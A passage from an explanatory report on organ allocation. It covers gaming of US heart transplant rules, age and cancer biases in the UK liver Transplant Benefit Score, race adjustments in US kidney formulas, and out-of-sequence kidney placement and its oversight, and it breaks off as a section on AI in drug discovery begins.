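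Centres also respond to public ratings. An American registry rates them on deaths among waiting patients, how quickly patients receive a transplant, and whether the organ survives for one year. The registry adjusts for risk, but Anagnostides and colleagues doubt that it adjusts enough. If it doesn't, a surgeon who accepts a doubtful heart may damage the centre's rating, while the harm from a refusal is harder to trace. Heart acceptance rates rise slightly in May, just after an April reporting deadline, which would fit with centres putting off riskier operations until the next period. The data do not establish the motive.

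Better formulas can make manipulation harder. American hospitals could once move liver patients up the list by reporting that the patients were in intensive care, and federal prosecutors sued three Chicago centres, alleging that some of these reports were false. The system now uses a score that estimates how urgently a patient needs a liver. Anagnostides and colleagues want heart allocation to rely less on treatments that doctors choose. They also propose random audits, with penalties when a review board finds no clinical justification for a device. Doctors must already justify using these devices with measurements, but the researchers think the rules leave too much room for gaming.

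## Can reviewing single organ offers reveal an unfair ranking formula?

The American heart rules gave doctors a reason to change their patients' treatment. A formula can also disadvantage a group of patients even when every doctor reports honestly, and the British liver scheme has faced this complaint for years.

In March 2018, a national ranking replaced the local centre's choice of recipient for many livers. Software orders most adults on the list by their Transplant Benefit Score, which estimates how much longer a patient would live with the liver on offer than without a transplant.

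### How the score measures benefit

The score applies to livers from brain-dead donors, about half of all donated livers. When a donor's heart has stopped instead, a nearby centre gets the liver and chooses the patient itself. Children, people with sudden liver failure and people who need several organs come before the scored patients. The software also randomly reserves about one in ten livers for patients with less common conditions and ranks those patients by waiting time.

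BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* and Drezga‐Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, both count 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The current policy, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), lists 16 and six:

- *All patients*: age, type of liver disease, year of joining the list, five blood tests, fluid in the abdomen, earlier abdominal surgery, kidney support and whether the patient is in hospital.
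- *Patients with liver cancer only*: hepatitis C, the number of tumours, the size of the largest and the level of a tumour marker in the blood.
- *Donors*: age, cause of death, diabetes, type of donor, blood group match and whether surgeons could split the liver between two patients.

Two of these currently have little effect. All scored livers come from the same type of donor, and in May 2023 NHS Blood and Transplant set the effect of being in hospital to zero for patients without cancer.

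Statisticians used past registry data to build one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. If *S*₁(*t*) is the chance that a patient is alive *t* years after receiving this liver, and *S*₀(*t*) is the chance without a transplant, the score is

∫₀⁵ [*S*₁(*t*) − *S*₀(*t*)] d*t*

This is the area between the two survival curves over five years, which is the extra time the patient can expect to live within that period. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, confirms the five-year limit but describes the score more simply, as the difference in a patient's chances of being alive after five years. However, researchers who have calculated scores report them in days, which fits the formula above.

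### What the five-year limit hides

Suppose a liver suits two patients, a 30-year-old woman and a 65-year-old man, and doctors know exactly how long each would live. The real score averages over many possible survival times, but the limit works the same way.

| | Woman aged 30 | Man aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 3 | 1 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 34 | 13 |
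| Full gain | 31 | 12 |
| Years with a transplant that the score counts | 5 | 5 |
| Gain that the score counts | 2 | 4 |

The man ranks first, although the woman would gain 19 more years than he would. The limit excludes 29 of her 31 years and eight of his 12 from their scores. If a new drug allowed her to live to 100 after the transplant, her score would still be 2.

One can still argue for giving him the liver, because he has a year to live, while she has three years in which another liver may arrive, and if it does, both survive. But new patients in his position keep joining the list, and each can overtake her while her health declines.

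Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the developers chose five years because they had data for that period but not for a longer one. They also point out that this limit makes the transplant half of the formula barely separate one patient from another. About 85 percent of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so expected survival within the limit is about 4.5 years for most groups. The score therefore mostly ranks people by how soon they would die without a new liver, even though predicting survival after the transplant was supposed to be its main advantage over the older British severity score.

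### Are younger patients worse off?

Researchers examined the effect of age using records of 1,808 patients at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh who had complete data and were ill enough to join the list. They combined these records with synthetic data and calculated scores. Patients aged 60 or over and patients aged 25 to 49 were equally ill by the older severity score, with a median of 56 in both groups. Yet the median Transplant Benefit Score was 1,317 days for those aged 60 or over and 706 days for the younger group.

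Almost all of this gap came from predicted survival *without* a transplant, which was 263 days for the older patients and 861 for the younger. Predicted survival after a transplant differed by only 26 days. If older patients really do die that much sooner than equally ill younger ones, the predictions are sound and the dispute is about whether urgency should outweigh decades of life. But the researchers warn that biases in the waiting-list data could make the predictions inaccurate, in which case the formula would also be factually wrong. In their model, some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer even though they were too well to meet the usual minimum for joining the list, whereas many younger patients had to be in the most urgent range to score that high.

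Waiting times also support this. Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. BBC News reports that the gap then roughly quadrupled to 156 days, although the headline suggests that the wait itself quadrupled. These averages don't account for differences in disease between the age groups.

A Financial Times investigation in November 2023, which Narayanan and colleagues summarise, made the complaint widely known. It described Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who learned of the score by accident and found that her doctors knew little about it and could not override it. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, no matter how ill they were.

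NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in the previous three financial years, and another 285 through other routes. These figures disprove Trivedi's claim as stated, but they don't show that young people had an equal chance, because that depends on how many were waiting and how ill they were.

The service's stronger defence is that the scheme saved lives. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years and that survival after transplant did not worsen. But some of the improvement may have come from sharing livers nationally, which began at the same time, rather than from the score.

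Later figures are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, tracks the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. That share was 10 to 11 percent before the scheme and has ranged from 6 to 12 percent since, a period that includes the pandemic. A fall in total deaths also doesn't settle whether the complaint about age is justified, since the total can fall while one age group does worse.

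### How having cancer lowered a patient's priority

The score also had a fault that is much harder to defend as a choice of values. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia and colleagues, 2023) found that giving simulated patients liver cancer lowered their chance of an offer. The formula predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without it. Narayanan and colleagues quote a finding that the score rarely directed livers to cancer patients in its first three years.

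The probable cause is that the developers used separate data, and so separate models, for patients with and without cancer. If the cancer patients in the data were younger or healthier in other ways, the cancer model would predict longer survival. Each model could look sensible to someone reading its weights, and the fault appears only when the same patient is run through both.

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates in October 2022, five months before Attia and colleagues' article appeared, so it already knew of a problem. The update corrected the bias against cancer patients but kept the five-year limit.

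### What a clinician can see in one offer

Clinicians considering an offer can judge whether the liver suits the named patient, but they can't see how the ranking would change if that patient were 30 years younger.

Reviews of single offers mostly leave out the patients whom the formula ranks too low. About 700 people are on the list at any time, but NHS Blood and Transplant reports a median of two named offers per donor. In September 2019, an untested software change altered the number of patients on liver match runs for eight days. If the change dropped someone from a run, that person's clinicians had no offer from it to question.

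Even a clinician who kept careful records would struggle to find a bias. Suppose young people make up 20 percent of equally ill patients and should get 20 percent of offers, but the formula gives them 10 percent. In ten offers, a clinician would expect two for young patients and might see one, but a fair formula would also produce one or none 38 percent of the time. In 500 offers across the country, about 100 should go to young patients, but only about 50 would. A fair formula would produce a number that low less than once in a million times. The national registry can therefore reveal the bias in a year or two, though one clinician might never be able to establish it.

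Experienced clinicians noticed signs of a problem in the patients who received no offers, rather than in the offers themselves. Nigel Heaton, a liver surgeon, told BBC News that he could see young patients deteriorating on the waiting list. His observation is good reason to investigate, although a surgeon at one centre can't tell whether the formula, a shortage of suitable livers or the patients' diseases caused the delay.

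Centres also found a partial remedy in the livers they allocate themselves, which clinicians could use for patients who had missed out under the national score. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors usually diagnose before the age of 40. Its statement *NLOS* calls these livers "a lifeline" for some of the charity's members. But they come from donors whose hearts had stopped, and they carry about twice the risk of failing. The clinicians' discretion made up for some of the disadvantage but exposed the same patients to more risk, and the formula didn't change.

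### Who found the faults, and how?

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group identified the problem with age by reading the proposal, without any data. It told the service that "capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". Narayanan and colleagues note that the scheme's developers discussed the five-year limit in a 2024 paper but still did not mention this effect.

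Attia and colleagues needed the formula but not real patients' offers. Meredith used a similar method, using an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon who studies the score, to see the result for someone like her. Anyone can run this kind of test with little effort before a scheme starts, by entering a patient, changing one fact, and checking whether the new result makes sense.

To measure how much harm a formula has done, reviewers need records of everyone who joined the list, including those who died, became too ill or never received an offer. They also need a measure of illness from outside the formula, as the Edinburgh researchers had. If they compared only patients with equal scores, the groups would look fairly treated by definition. The records should also follow patients for more than five years, because a database that stops there leaves out the same later years as the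 score.

NHS Blood and Transplant's 2025 review, part of its routine monitoring, reports that the age mix of people receiving livers covered by the scheme changed significantly over time, while the median age of adults joining the list stayed between 54 and 56. This change justifies looking further but doesn't prove unfairness, because a scheme designed to move livers to more urgent patients should change who receives them.

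Looking only for suspicious inputs can mislead a reviewer. Narayanan and colleagues argue that the outcome a formula predicts often matters more for fairness than its inputs, and they are wary of simply deleting age. They would prefer longer-term data, or a constraint that keeps recipients' ages close to an agreed distribution. Deleting age would be easier to explain to the public, but if age does predict death on the waiting list, deleting it would also cause some older patients to die.

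### A race adjustment outside the ranking formula

In the United States, a formula for estimating kidney function delayed Black patients' access to kidneys even though the ranking did not include race. Patients there start to collect waiting time when they begin dialysis or when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. Laboratories estimate kidney function from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. For years, the standard equations also raised the estimate for Black patients, because Black participants in the original studies had, on average, more creatinine in their blood at the same measured kidney function.

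The 2009 equation multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.159. Suppose two women have the same age and blood result, and the equation gives 18 before any adjustment. The white woman qualifies, but the Black woman does not because her estimate is raised to 20.9. She qualifies only when her unadjusted result falls to about 17.3. If her kidneys lose three units of function a year, she starts collecting waiting time about 11 months later than a white woman with the same test results.

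Doctors saw the adjustment in case after case, because many laboratory reports printed two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. Most treated it as a correct medical calculation. By the time a patient reached a match run, the delay appeared only as a later start date, so a surgeon considering an offer had no reason to suspect a delay.

Doctors, medical students and researchers challenged the practice, and in September 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended an equation without race. The new equation tends to underestimate kidney function slightly in Black patients and overestimate it in others. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the American allocation rules, banned race-based estimates for transplant candidates in July 2022.

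Changing the equation helped future patients, but those already on the waiting list still had the wrong start dates. From January 2023, the OPTN gave hospitals a year to find Black patients on their lists who would have qualified earlier and to apply for the missing time. By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 had regained time, an average of two years each, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing, which then ran the system. Under the points system described earlier, two years of waiting earns as many points as being 250 nautical miles closer to the kidney. The correction relied on old laboratory results, and it came too late for patients who had died or had never been referred for a transplant.

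The OPTN also changed how it rates kidneys. The old KDPI formula set the estimated risk of failure about 20 percent higher for a kidney from a Black donor than for one from an otherwise identical donor, because kidneys from Black donors had failed sooner on average. Researchers have linked much of that difference to variants of a gene called *APOL1*, but only a minority of Black donors carry the high-risk combination, so the formula marked down many good kidneys. A surgeon who saw a KDPI of 88 percent could not tell how much of it came from the donor's race, and a filter set at 85 percent would have removed the kidney before the surgeon saw it.

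In October 2024 the OPTN removed race from the formula. It also removed the donor's hepatitis C status, because drugs can now cure that infection. Because the KDPI is a relative score, the revision improved the scores of kidneys from Black donors and slightly worsened the scores of some others.

### How quickly did the British scheme change?

British patients have waited longer for a correction. In October 2024 the British Liver Trust (2024) welcomed a new priority for people with long-term liver disease whose organs suddenly begin to fail. Many are young adults, and 70 percent had been dying within 28 days. These patients now come ahead of those ranked by score. The change helps a small group, with 22 registrations in 2024/25, and does not help young people who are declining slowly.

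NHS Blood and Transplant also ordered a formal review of the whole scheme. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) asked for more weight on years of life beyond the five-year limit. According to PSC Support, the draft recommendations of September 2025 would base priority on need, with quality of life as part of the measure, and stop using age as an unadjusted variable. They would also give patients a calculator for their own score and a way to appeal.

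Manas (2025) wrote in *Medical Director Bulletin*, the service's update for transplant staff, that the review was complete by the end of the year and would move to implementation. The policy that took effect that October still ranked patients by the Transplant Benefit Score and still included age. PSC Support noted with concern that the service had left changes it had agreed to make unimplemented for more than five years. Even when reviewers find a fault and agree on the remedy, patients don't benefit until someone has the money and staff to rewrite the software.

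### Who should choose the weights?

Better data could show whether older patients die sooner without a transplant, but not which aim the scheme should serve. When the British Liver Trust asked patients for their views, it described three possible aims: offering the liver to the person closest to death, the person who would live longest with it, or the person whose life it would extend the most. It explained that a different person would get the liver under each aim. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, told BBC News that any change in favour of one group would disadvantage another.

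The public may also draw distinctions that a statistician would not. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues asked 172 British adults which predictions should affect who gets a liver. More than three-quarters accepted predictions about whether patients would take their medicine or drink less alcohol, but only about a fifth accepted predictions about patients' contribution to society. The sample is too small to base policy on, but the question matters for the current score because hepatitis C status, which the formula uses for cancer patients, can partly stand in for drug use.

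Another reason to consult people is practical. Hann and Neuberger (2023) point out in *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* that donation depends on public support, and that donations in Germany fell sharply after doctors falsified data to favour some patients.

The United States gave patients a larger role when it redesigned its kidney formula. David Robinson, who wrote a book about the process, told Marketplace that patients, relatives and donors all have a voice in the design. At a 2007 meeting in Dallas about the redesign, a man with an inherited kidney disease was the first speaker who was neither a medical doctor nor a PhD, according to Data & Society, a research institute. An early proposal would have ranked patients by the years of life a transplant would add. This would have sent more kidneys to younger patients, the opposite of the British problem. The scheme that began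 in 2014 used life expectancy only for the best fifth of kidneys.

That redesign took a decade, and Narayanan and colleagues note that a far worse system stayed in use throughout. Consultation also does not guarantee influence. The British service asked for comments in 2015, received an accurate warning about the five-year limit and launched the scheme with the limit in place. If it had been required to publish an answer to each objection, with worked examples for patients of different ages, it would have had to defend the result in advance. Some corrections need less debate. The OPTN banned the race adjustment ten months after the task force's recommendation, without first reconsidering how much waiting time should count.

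## What happens when people depart from the computed organ ranking?

Correcting a formula helps patients only if people follow the ranking it produces, and in the United States the staff who offer donated organs have often departed from it. **Out-of-sequence allocation** means offering or giving an organ to a patient in a way that departs from policy and from the match run, the computed ranking of patients for that organ. A surgeon who refuses a kidney for one patient stays within the rules, because the offer then moves to the next patient. The kidney goes out of sequence when staff at a procurement organisation skip patients without offering it to them. These organisations are the regional non-profits that arrange offers.

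A New York Times investigation, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025), described a man who was passed over for a kidney that went to another man 3,557 places below him on the list. The Times found that officials had skipped patients in nearly 20 percent of the previous year's transplants from deceased donors.

### Why staff skip patients

Suppose surgeons remove a donor's kidneys at midnight, and by morning ten centres have refused one of them. The kidney is deteriorating, so staff call a hospital that often takes kidneys others turn down. The hospital accepts it and gives it to whichever of its patients it considers suitable. Patients who ranked above the recipient but had not yet been offered the kidney are skipped, and their doctors may never learn that it was available.

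Transplant centres differ greatly in which organs they accept. Neergaard (2026), in *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine*, cites a large study in which the speed of getting a kidney varied about 16-fold between centres. One reason is that some surgeons have more experience with extra arteries or with kidneys from older, sicker donors. About one in five donated organs goes unused, usually because nobody found a recipient in time. AOPO's *The Reality of Kidney Nonuse* (2025) counts 9,266 kidneys recovered in 2024 but never transplanted.

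The Association of Organ Procurement Organizations (AOPO) speaks for the staff who decide when to skip patients on the ranking. In its reply to the New York Times, AOPO (2025) said that transplant centres have incentives to avoid medically complicated organs, which puts procurement organisations under pressure to prevent waste. Federal regulators also hold these organisations accountable for how many recovered organs reach a patient. On this account, staff override the ranking using information it lacks about which surgeons are likely to accept the organ. But unlike a supply-chain planner's change to an order, skipping passes over a particular patient who ranked higher.

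### Two kidneys from one donor

Comparing kidneys placed out of sequence with all others can't show whether staff were right, because the out-of-sequence kidneys may have been worse in ways the KDPI does not measure. In *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by comparing kidneys from the same donor. From 92,258 kidneys transplanted from match runs between 2020 and 2024, they kept those from donors with at least one kidney that went out of sequence, which left 15,602 kidneys from 8,544 donors. Both kidneys went out of sequence for 2,745 of these donors, and another 1,486 donors contributed only one kidney each, which went out of sequence. For the remaining 4,313, about half, one kidney went out of sequence and the other went to a patient in the normal order.

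The two kidneys in such a split pair come from the same donor, so they share the same donor age, medical history, cause of death and KDPI. If the donor's health had made normal placement impossible, it should have done so for both kidneys, yet a centre accepted one through ordinary offers. The other kidney may still have had a fault of its own, such as an injury or an unusual artery, which the national data do not record.

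Out-of-sequence kidney transplants rose from 328 in 2020 to 4,595 in 2024, when they made up 22.6 percent of deceased-donor kidney transplants. In the split pairs, they rose from 97 at 15 procurement organisations to 1,698 at all 56 then operating. Staff also began skipping patients much earlier in the ranking. For the out-of-sequence kidney in these pairs, the median position of the first patient skipped moved from 393rd to 28th.

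That drop probably exaggerates how much sooner staff gave up. Most of it came in 2021, when staff began offering kidneys across circles of 250 nautical miles under new rules. The wider circles probably mixed patients from more centres near the top of each list, so staff could hear from ten centres within the first few dozen places. The median number of centres that received an offer before the first skip fell only from 14 to 10.

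The table compares the two kidneys in the split pairs over all five years.

| | Kidney placed in sequence | Kidney placed out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's median place on the match run | 9th | 462nd |
| Median time in cold storage | 19.4 hours | 24.1 hours |
| Median distance travelled | 122 nautical miles | 164 nautical miles |
| Recipient's median age | 57 | 60 |
| Transplant before any dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
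| Median time on dialysis, for the rest | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| College degree or higher | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| Women | 43.1% | 33.9% |
| Black recipients | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| White recipients | 50.9% | 55.4% |
| Asian recipients | 6.5% | 10.9% |

These figures weaken the case that the practice is efficient. The second kidney travelled further and was kept cold for almost five hours longer. A centre that has just accepted one kidney from a donor is an obvious place to offer the other, but even in 2024 only 14.8 percent of the out-of-sequence kidneys went to that centre. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a centre may not want to take the same risk twice. That explanation is less convincing for the best kidneys, those with a KDPI of 20 percent or less, which made up 11.4 percent of the pairs.

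The data contain one hint of a medical reason. Right kidneys made up 57.7 percent of the out-of-sequence group, although each pair has one right and one left. A right kidney has a shorter vein, which makes it harder to implant, so some centres may have wanted only the left. This can explain only part of the practice, because the other 42.3 percent were left kidneys.

### Who gained, and did they live longer?

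The differences in the table can arise without anyone favouring wealthier patients. Rank depends largely on waiting time, so a recipient several hundred places down will usually have waited less. Patients who join the list before they need dialysis have often had good access to specialists, and they are probably more likely to have private insurance. Skipping down the list therefore tends to move kidneys towards people who were already better off.

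Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in survival between recipients of out-of-sequence kidneys and other recipients. Better results might have justified some of the departures from the ranking. After statistical adjustment, recipients of out-of-sequence kidneys died at 0.84 times the rate of the others (95 percent confidence interval 0.70 to 1.02), and their kidneys failed at 0.87 times the rate (0.70 to 1.08). The adjustment covered age, diabetes, insurance and several other characteristics but not time on dialysis, so even this small apparent advantage may reflect healthier recipients. About 70 percent of these transplants took place in 2023 or 2024, and the study used data files from March 2025, so a difference that takes five years to appear would not show up yet.

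Transplant centres can also pass over their own patients, by refusing a kidney for those near the top of the ranking and accepting it for someone lower down. Gupta, Huang and Martin (2026), in *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions*, looked for this in 27,793 transplants from 2015 to 2018, after removing cases with an obvious justification such as a child donor. They counted a transplant as targeted if the centre turned down at least four of its higher-ranked patients at once, either when it chose the recipient or afterwards. Targeted recipients waited 2.20 years, compared with 2.64 for others, and patients who were skipped at least once waited longer for their first offer. Overall, targeting did not significantly improve one-year survival, so there was no measurable medical benefit to offset the longer wait for others, though doctors may have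 had good reasons in individual cases.

### The case that skipping saves kidneys

Yu and colleagues studied only transplanted kidneys, so they cannot say how many of those allocated out of sequence would have gone to waste if staff had kept working down the list. The whole defence of out-of-sequence allocation depends on that number.

Some of the kidneys allocated out of sequence were clearly hard to place. *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation*, which covers 2022 and 2023, found that centres had already declined a third of them at least 100 times. It also found that the share of kidneys placed out of sequence ranged from zero to 43 percent between procurement organisations. Differences in donors and local centres surely explain some of that range, but probably not all of it, since some organisations placed no kidneys out of sequence.

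The clinical argument for departing from the ranking comes from the University of Wisconsin, where 89 of 498 kidney recipients between 2021 and 2024 received an out-of-sequence kidney. *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out-of-Sequence Kidney Allocation* (Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues, 2026) reports that these kidneys had spent longer in cold storage and came from donors whose blood tests showed worse kidney function. The recipients were older and less likely to have antibodies against many donors. An older patient may not need a kidney to last 30 years, and a patient with few antibodies is a safer choice when doctors must decide quickly. Survival after four years was similar to that of other recipients, and the two groups did not differ significantly in race or sex.

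With only 89 patients, the study could have missed a large difference in either direction. The adjusted risk of losing the kidney or dying was 0.72 times that of the other group, but the confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 1.54. The records also did not show why each kidney had gone out of sequence, so even the doctors who transplanted them could not tell afterwards how many might have gone to waste.

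The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, rejects the defence that skipping keeps organs from going unused. It notes that the number of unused organs rose as skipping rose. This is weak evidence by itself, because a growing supply of difficult kidneys would increase both. *HRSA Feedback on the OPTN's Proposed AOOS Remediation Plan* (Lynch, 2025), a memo by the head of HRSA's transplant branch, cites a study with a better comparison. The study found no association between how much a procurement organisation increased its skipping from 2020 to 2023 and how its discards changed. Even so, increased skipping might have kept discards level at an organisation where they would otherwise have risen because its donors were getting older.

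### What the law allows

On 21 February 2025 the US health secretary directed the OPTN to deal with out-of-sequence allocation. The federal transplant rules include a clause on wastage. If a centre receives an organ that the intended patient cannot use, perhaps because of a sudden infection, the clause lets the centre give it to another suitable patient. In a letter dated the same day as the directive, HRSA said that this power belongs to transplant centres, not to procurement organisations. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, a public web page, quotes legal advice from the health department that even centres may use the clause only "to the extent that the organs would otherwise go to waste".

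On the department's reading, which is not a court ruling, staff who skip patients to save a kidney break the rules unless OPTN policy provides another way to place it. The OPTN had let individual organisations try their own methods of faster placement under a variance, but had paused this by July 2025. Lynch also rejected tolerating some minimum rate of skipping before a review, writing that there should be "no acceptable threshold for non-compliance". For the moment, this left staff with no approved way to speed up the placement of a deteriorating kidney. Lynch accepted that the government would have to watch for a rise in unused organs.

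### Records that do not explain the decision

When staff skip a patient, they enter a bypass code. The OPTN uses five codes to identify out-of-sequence allocation:

- *861*: an operational reason at the procurement organisation
- *862*: medical urgency concerning the donor
- *863*: no offer because of an attempt at expedited placement
- *887*: not offered, expedited placement
- *799*: other, with a written explanation

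Yu and colleagues found code 863 on almost 13.8 million skipped offers. The code shows that staff were trying to place a kidney quickly, but not why that kidney needed quick placement. The reasons that centres give for refusing are little more informative. By 2024, "other" was the most common reason for refusals made before staff left the sequence. In the split pairs, centres often cited the donor when refusing, although another centre had accepted a kidney from the same donor.

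For years the OPTN relied on case review to police departures from the ranking. Its president told HRSA in September 2024 that the network would continue to monitor "every single allocation of every single deceased donor organ" (Formica, 2024). Skipping had been growing throughout those years. HRSA later asked procurement organisations about the monthly reviews and concluded that the reviews had not led to meaningful action (HRSA, *Notice of Change in Monthly Routine Allocation Review*). A reviewer has little reason to object to one kidney coded for expedited placement, but an organisation that uses the code for a quarter of its kidneys, and offers many of those to only a few centres first, should have to explain why.

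HRSA therefore moved towards reviewing patterns of departures. In August 2025 it launched a public dashboard that tracks departures by organisation and period, according to HRSA's *HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant System with New Surveillance Tool*. HRSA also produces monthly reports on each procurement organisation, showing how early staff skip patients, how good the kidneys are and which hospitals receive them. The receiving hospitals matter because, according to the New York Times, staff often skipped patients to save time and money or to steer organs to favoured hospitals.

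These tools depend on the match-run records, which may be unreliable. In a letter of 2 December 2025, HRSA (2025) described "open offers", in which a centre accepts a kidney for one patient, then gives it to a backup patient. Staff at the procurement organisation typically then change the first patient's "yes" to a "no", so the final record shows a refusal that never happened and the backup patient appears to have been next in line. HRSA also found other answers that had changed in unexpected ways, including "no" to "yes" and "yes" to "bypass". It called these findings preliminary and noted that open offers are meant to speed up transplants, so the letter is not evidence of deliberate concealment. But a researcher who sees only the latest answer can't reconstruct what happened, and Yu and colleagues warn that their count may be too low for a similar reason.

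### Has skipping fallen?

*Good news for the weekend?*, by aritang, quotes a January 2026 New York Times report that patients higher on the ranking were skipped in about 9 percent of recent transplants, less than half the 2024 rate.

Official figures support a fall in out-of-sequence allocation but do not confirm its size. The dashboard showed 15.2 percent of allocations out of sequence in June 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* gives national medians for procurement organisations of 15.5 percent of all organs and 18.5 percent of kidneys placed out of sequence in the year to November 2025. Most of that year came before the dashboard, so a later drop to 9 percent is possible. In April 2026 the board of the OPTN (2026) heard that "early data" showed a reduction since 2025 and that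 closer oversight seemed to have changed behaviour. Some of the decline could still reflect how offers are recorded rather than a change in practice, since an open offer with an altered answer does not count as a skip.

Donations fell in the same period, apparently for a different reason. Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* reports that the number of deceased kidney donors dropped from 15,937 in 2024 to 15,274 in 2025, with the decline starting in June. Thousands of people had left donor registries amid reports of organ removal from patients who still showed signs of life. Those reports concern donor safety rather than the order in which patients receive organs, although stories about skipped patients may have added to the mistrust.

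The drop in donors makes total transplants a poor measure of the crackdown's effect, so transplants per donor are more informative. Deceased kidney donors fell by about 4 percent, but transplants of their kidneys fell by only about 1 percent. UNOS's *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* reports 21,052 of these transplants for 2025. Axios also reports that fewer kidneys were discarded. If obeying the match run had caused widespread waste, transplants should have fallen faster than donors. However, procurement organisations may have stopped recovering some doubtful kidneys because they no longer expected to place them, which would lower discards without helping any patients.

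### A faster route within the rules

Defenders and critics of skipping could both accept a published rule for kidneys that need to be placed faster. In May 2025 the kidney committee of the OPTN (2025) discussed such a rule. Staff would first have to get an answer for every patient in certain priority groups. They could then start expedited placement if the donor had at least two of five features: age 60 or over, more than five years of high blood pressure, more than five years of diabetes, death declared after the heart stopped, or scarring above a set level in both kidneys. Six hours in cold storage would also be enough, whatever the donor's condition.

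The minutes of another committee meeting that August record an objection that nobody could audit the six-hour test, because the current system cannot establish how long a kidney had been cold when staff first offered it out of sequence (OPTN, 2025). The threshold also looks low, since even the kidneys placed in sequence in Yu and colleagues' pairs spent a median of 19.4 hours in the cold before transplant. Staff who wanted to depart from the list could wait until six hours had passed.

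By January 2026 an OPTN working group had a more promising idea, which the board discussed as "concurrent acceptance" (OPTN, 2026). Once a kidney qualified for the faster route, several centres would consider it at the same time under a deadline, and it would still go to the highest-ranked patient whose centre accepted. If centres accepted for the 40th, 90th and 700th patients, the 40th would receive it. This would save most of the time staff spend waiting for one answer after another, without letting them choose the hospital. An algorithm that flags hard-to-place kidneys early could start the process sooner.

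None of this is policy yet. The working group's proposals still needed legal review and public comment in January, some parts were on hold in April, and the board did not take them up in its open session in June, according to the OPTN (2026) summary. The old variance could still provide a way to test them. In September 2025 the network's executive committee authorised extending the variance to the end of 2026, and the OPTN (2025) board summary lists board approval, a time limit and a public description as requirements for any method tried under it. Introducing the new route on different dates in different regions would show whether it reduces waste, which the existing data cannot show.

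Skipping patients has delayed improvements to the ranking. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) says the agency told the OPTN to pause work on continuous distribution, a planned system that would replace priority categories with a single score, until it had dealt with departures from the current ranking.

### What a justified override would have to record

The health department's test for centres, whether an organ would otherwise go to waste, is a reasonable one for any override of the match run. Nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened, so a reviewer needs the evidence that staff had when they decided. That would include:

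- *The kidney*: how long it had been cold, any biopsy result, and any damage to that kidney in particular.
- *The offers so far*: which centres had answered, when and why, with every original answer preserved even if someone changed it later.
- *The patients skipped*: who they were, and why waiting for their centres would have endangered the kidney.
- *The choice of hospital and recipient*: why staff called that hospital, and why it chose that patient over its own higher-ranked ones.
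- *The result*: whether the kidney was transplanted, how it performed, and what happened to the donor's other kidney.

The OPTN plans to require a documented justification whenever staff use the "other" code, and the working group's draft definition of an offer would require an electronic, time-stamped message about a specific donor and patient. Before a kidney arrives, staff also need to set a rule for choosing the hospital. The Organ Donation Alliance's *Advancements in Action* describes a procurement organisation that ranks centres twice a year by their record of accepting difficult kidneys, adjusted for geography. An outsider could then check whether staff had called the top-ranked centres or a hospital they preferred.

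A coordinator trying to place a deteriorating kidney has no time to write a paragraph about each of 400 skipped patients. The offer system would have to record the times, answers and names automatically, so that the coordinator only has to explain why there was no time to offer the kidney in ranked order.

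## What does AI decide in drug discovery, and what do laboratory tests check?

Drug researchers can usually wait for an experiment to check an AI model's prediction. If a model predicts that a molecule will block a protein, chemists can make the molecule and measure whether it does. A wrong prediction at this stage wastes money and a few weeks, but it harms no patient. By contrast, transplant coordinators who depart from the waiting list to place a deteriorating donor kidney never find out what would have happened if they had followed the list.

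Drug discovery is a long series of predictions and tests. It starts with a target, usually a protein whose activity seems to contribute to a disease, and ends with trials in people for the few candidate drugs that get that far.

| Step | What AI can produce | Who normally chooses | What evidence follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | A ranked list of proteins linked to the disease | Biologists and research managers | Cell and animal experiments; a real answer only from patients, years later |
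| Proposing molecules | New chemical structures, or existing drugs with a possible new use | Chemists, who set the requirements | None until someone makes or buys the molecule |
| Predicting properties | Estimates of binding, absorption and toxicity | Software, using cut-offs that chemists set | Measurements of the molecules that pass |
| Ranking | A shortlist | Chemists, who add and remove molecules | Results for the shortlist only |
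| Making the molecule | A sequence of chemical reactions | Chemists | Whether the reactions produce the right molecule |
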